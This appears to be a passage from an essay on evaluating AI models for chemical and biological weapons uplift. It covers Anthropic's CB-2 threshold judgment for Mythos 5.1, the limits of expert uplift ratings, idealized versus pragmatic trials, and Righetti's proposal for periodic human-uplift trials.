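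A model crosses CB-2, a higher threshold, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold. That decision rules out a capability, so the upper-bound argument applies. But the human results in the card come from experts who developed scenarios with the model and then rated its uplift, not from a comparison between people with and without the model. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

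These ratings measure what experts believe the model added. In a separate exercise on crop disease, seven of nine participants said they needed the model to complete the task, but no group tried it without the model. Experts may be good judges of their own work, but a comparison group is meant to test such beliefs. With only three chemists, replacing one could also change the overall result.

The outside reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but object that the finding depends too heavily on the subjective judgments of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They are especially concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it gave outsiders access to assess some other risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a section on external review of the company's periodic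 risk reports, and the reviewers want something similar for each major model. This seems a reasonable request, because a claim that a model lacks an ability rests on many premises.

### Idealized trials first, or realistic ones from the start

Drug developers usually begin with idealized trials. *Tempering implementation optimism* summarizes the view of the prevention researcher Flay, who held that a treatment should show efficacy before anyone tests its effectiveness. A practical reason, according to Thabane and colleagues, is that a null pragmatic trial is much easier to interpret if the treatment has already worked under good conditions.

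Cost is another reason. Suppose an idealized study costs $0.5 million and a realistic one $2 million, and researchers run the second only if the first finds an effect. If the first study clears a share q of models, the average cost per model is

0.5 + (1 − q) × 2 million dollars

This is less than $2 million whenever q is above 25 per cent, the ratio of the two costs. The saving disappears if hardly any models pass the first study. Roughly this has happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests, which no longer clear its models. An idealized trial with people might still clear some models, but only if its premises hold.

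Treweek and Zwarenstein recommend starting with an idealized trial only when researchers understand how a treatment works. Otherwise they would start with a pragmatic trial and, if one group of patients responds unusually well, follow it with a narrower trial of that group. Nobody understands well how AI helps people in a laboratory. Active Site's results surprised most experts, and the clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, a largely manual task. By Treweek and Zwarenstein's rule, researchers should therefore start with pragmatic trials and use them to find out who benefits and at which steps.

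Running an explanatory trial first and a pragmatic one afterward would also take too long. A drug stays the same through years of testing, but newer models would replace an AI model before the second trial ended. It is better to run the two kinds of study in parallel on different models. Decisions about unreleased models need quick, idealized studies, because no one has yet used those models in ordinary conditions. Longer, realistic trials can use models that are already public, and researchers can use the results to improve the quick studies.

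### Righetti's proposal for two trials a year

Righetti's proposal, published in February 2026, is similar. He considers a full trial for every model infeasible because a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release date. Under his proposal, developers would keep testing each model with benchmarks, and a separate series of detailed trials, perhaps two a year at first, would check what the benchmark scores mean for human performance.

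He limits the proposal to releases that developers can partly reverse. A company that keeps control of its model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The proposal fails for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. It also fails if the possible harm is too great to accept for even a few months, or if the next trial is too far away.

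Results could take longer than "twice a year" suggests. If a model just missed one trial, the next would start six months later and run for eight weeks. Active Site took more than five months to publish its results, so at that pace the findings would arrive about 13 months after the model's release. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only three months apart. Researchers could shorten the wait by adding new models to a trial already under way and giving developers early results, but the proposal would still work better for checking benchmarks than for deciding about any particular model.

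Righetti thinks finding people who can organise such a study is a bigger obstacle than money, since AI companies could pool the cost or government institutes could run the trials. He suggests building permanent teams so that each trial does not start from nothing. He also wants work to begin now on trials with experts, which will be harder to design, and recommends recording forecasts before each trial so that everyone can see whether the result was a surprise.

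Righetti distinguishes between when a developer should start building safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. A trial can help with the second decision, but its results come too late for the first, because the filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Developers who introduce safeguards early can also use customers' complaints to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions their models refuse. Righetti therefore advises developers to have tested safeguards ready before any trial shows they are necessary, and to decide in advance which results would require using them.
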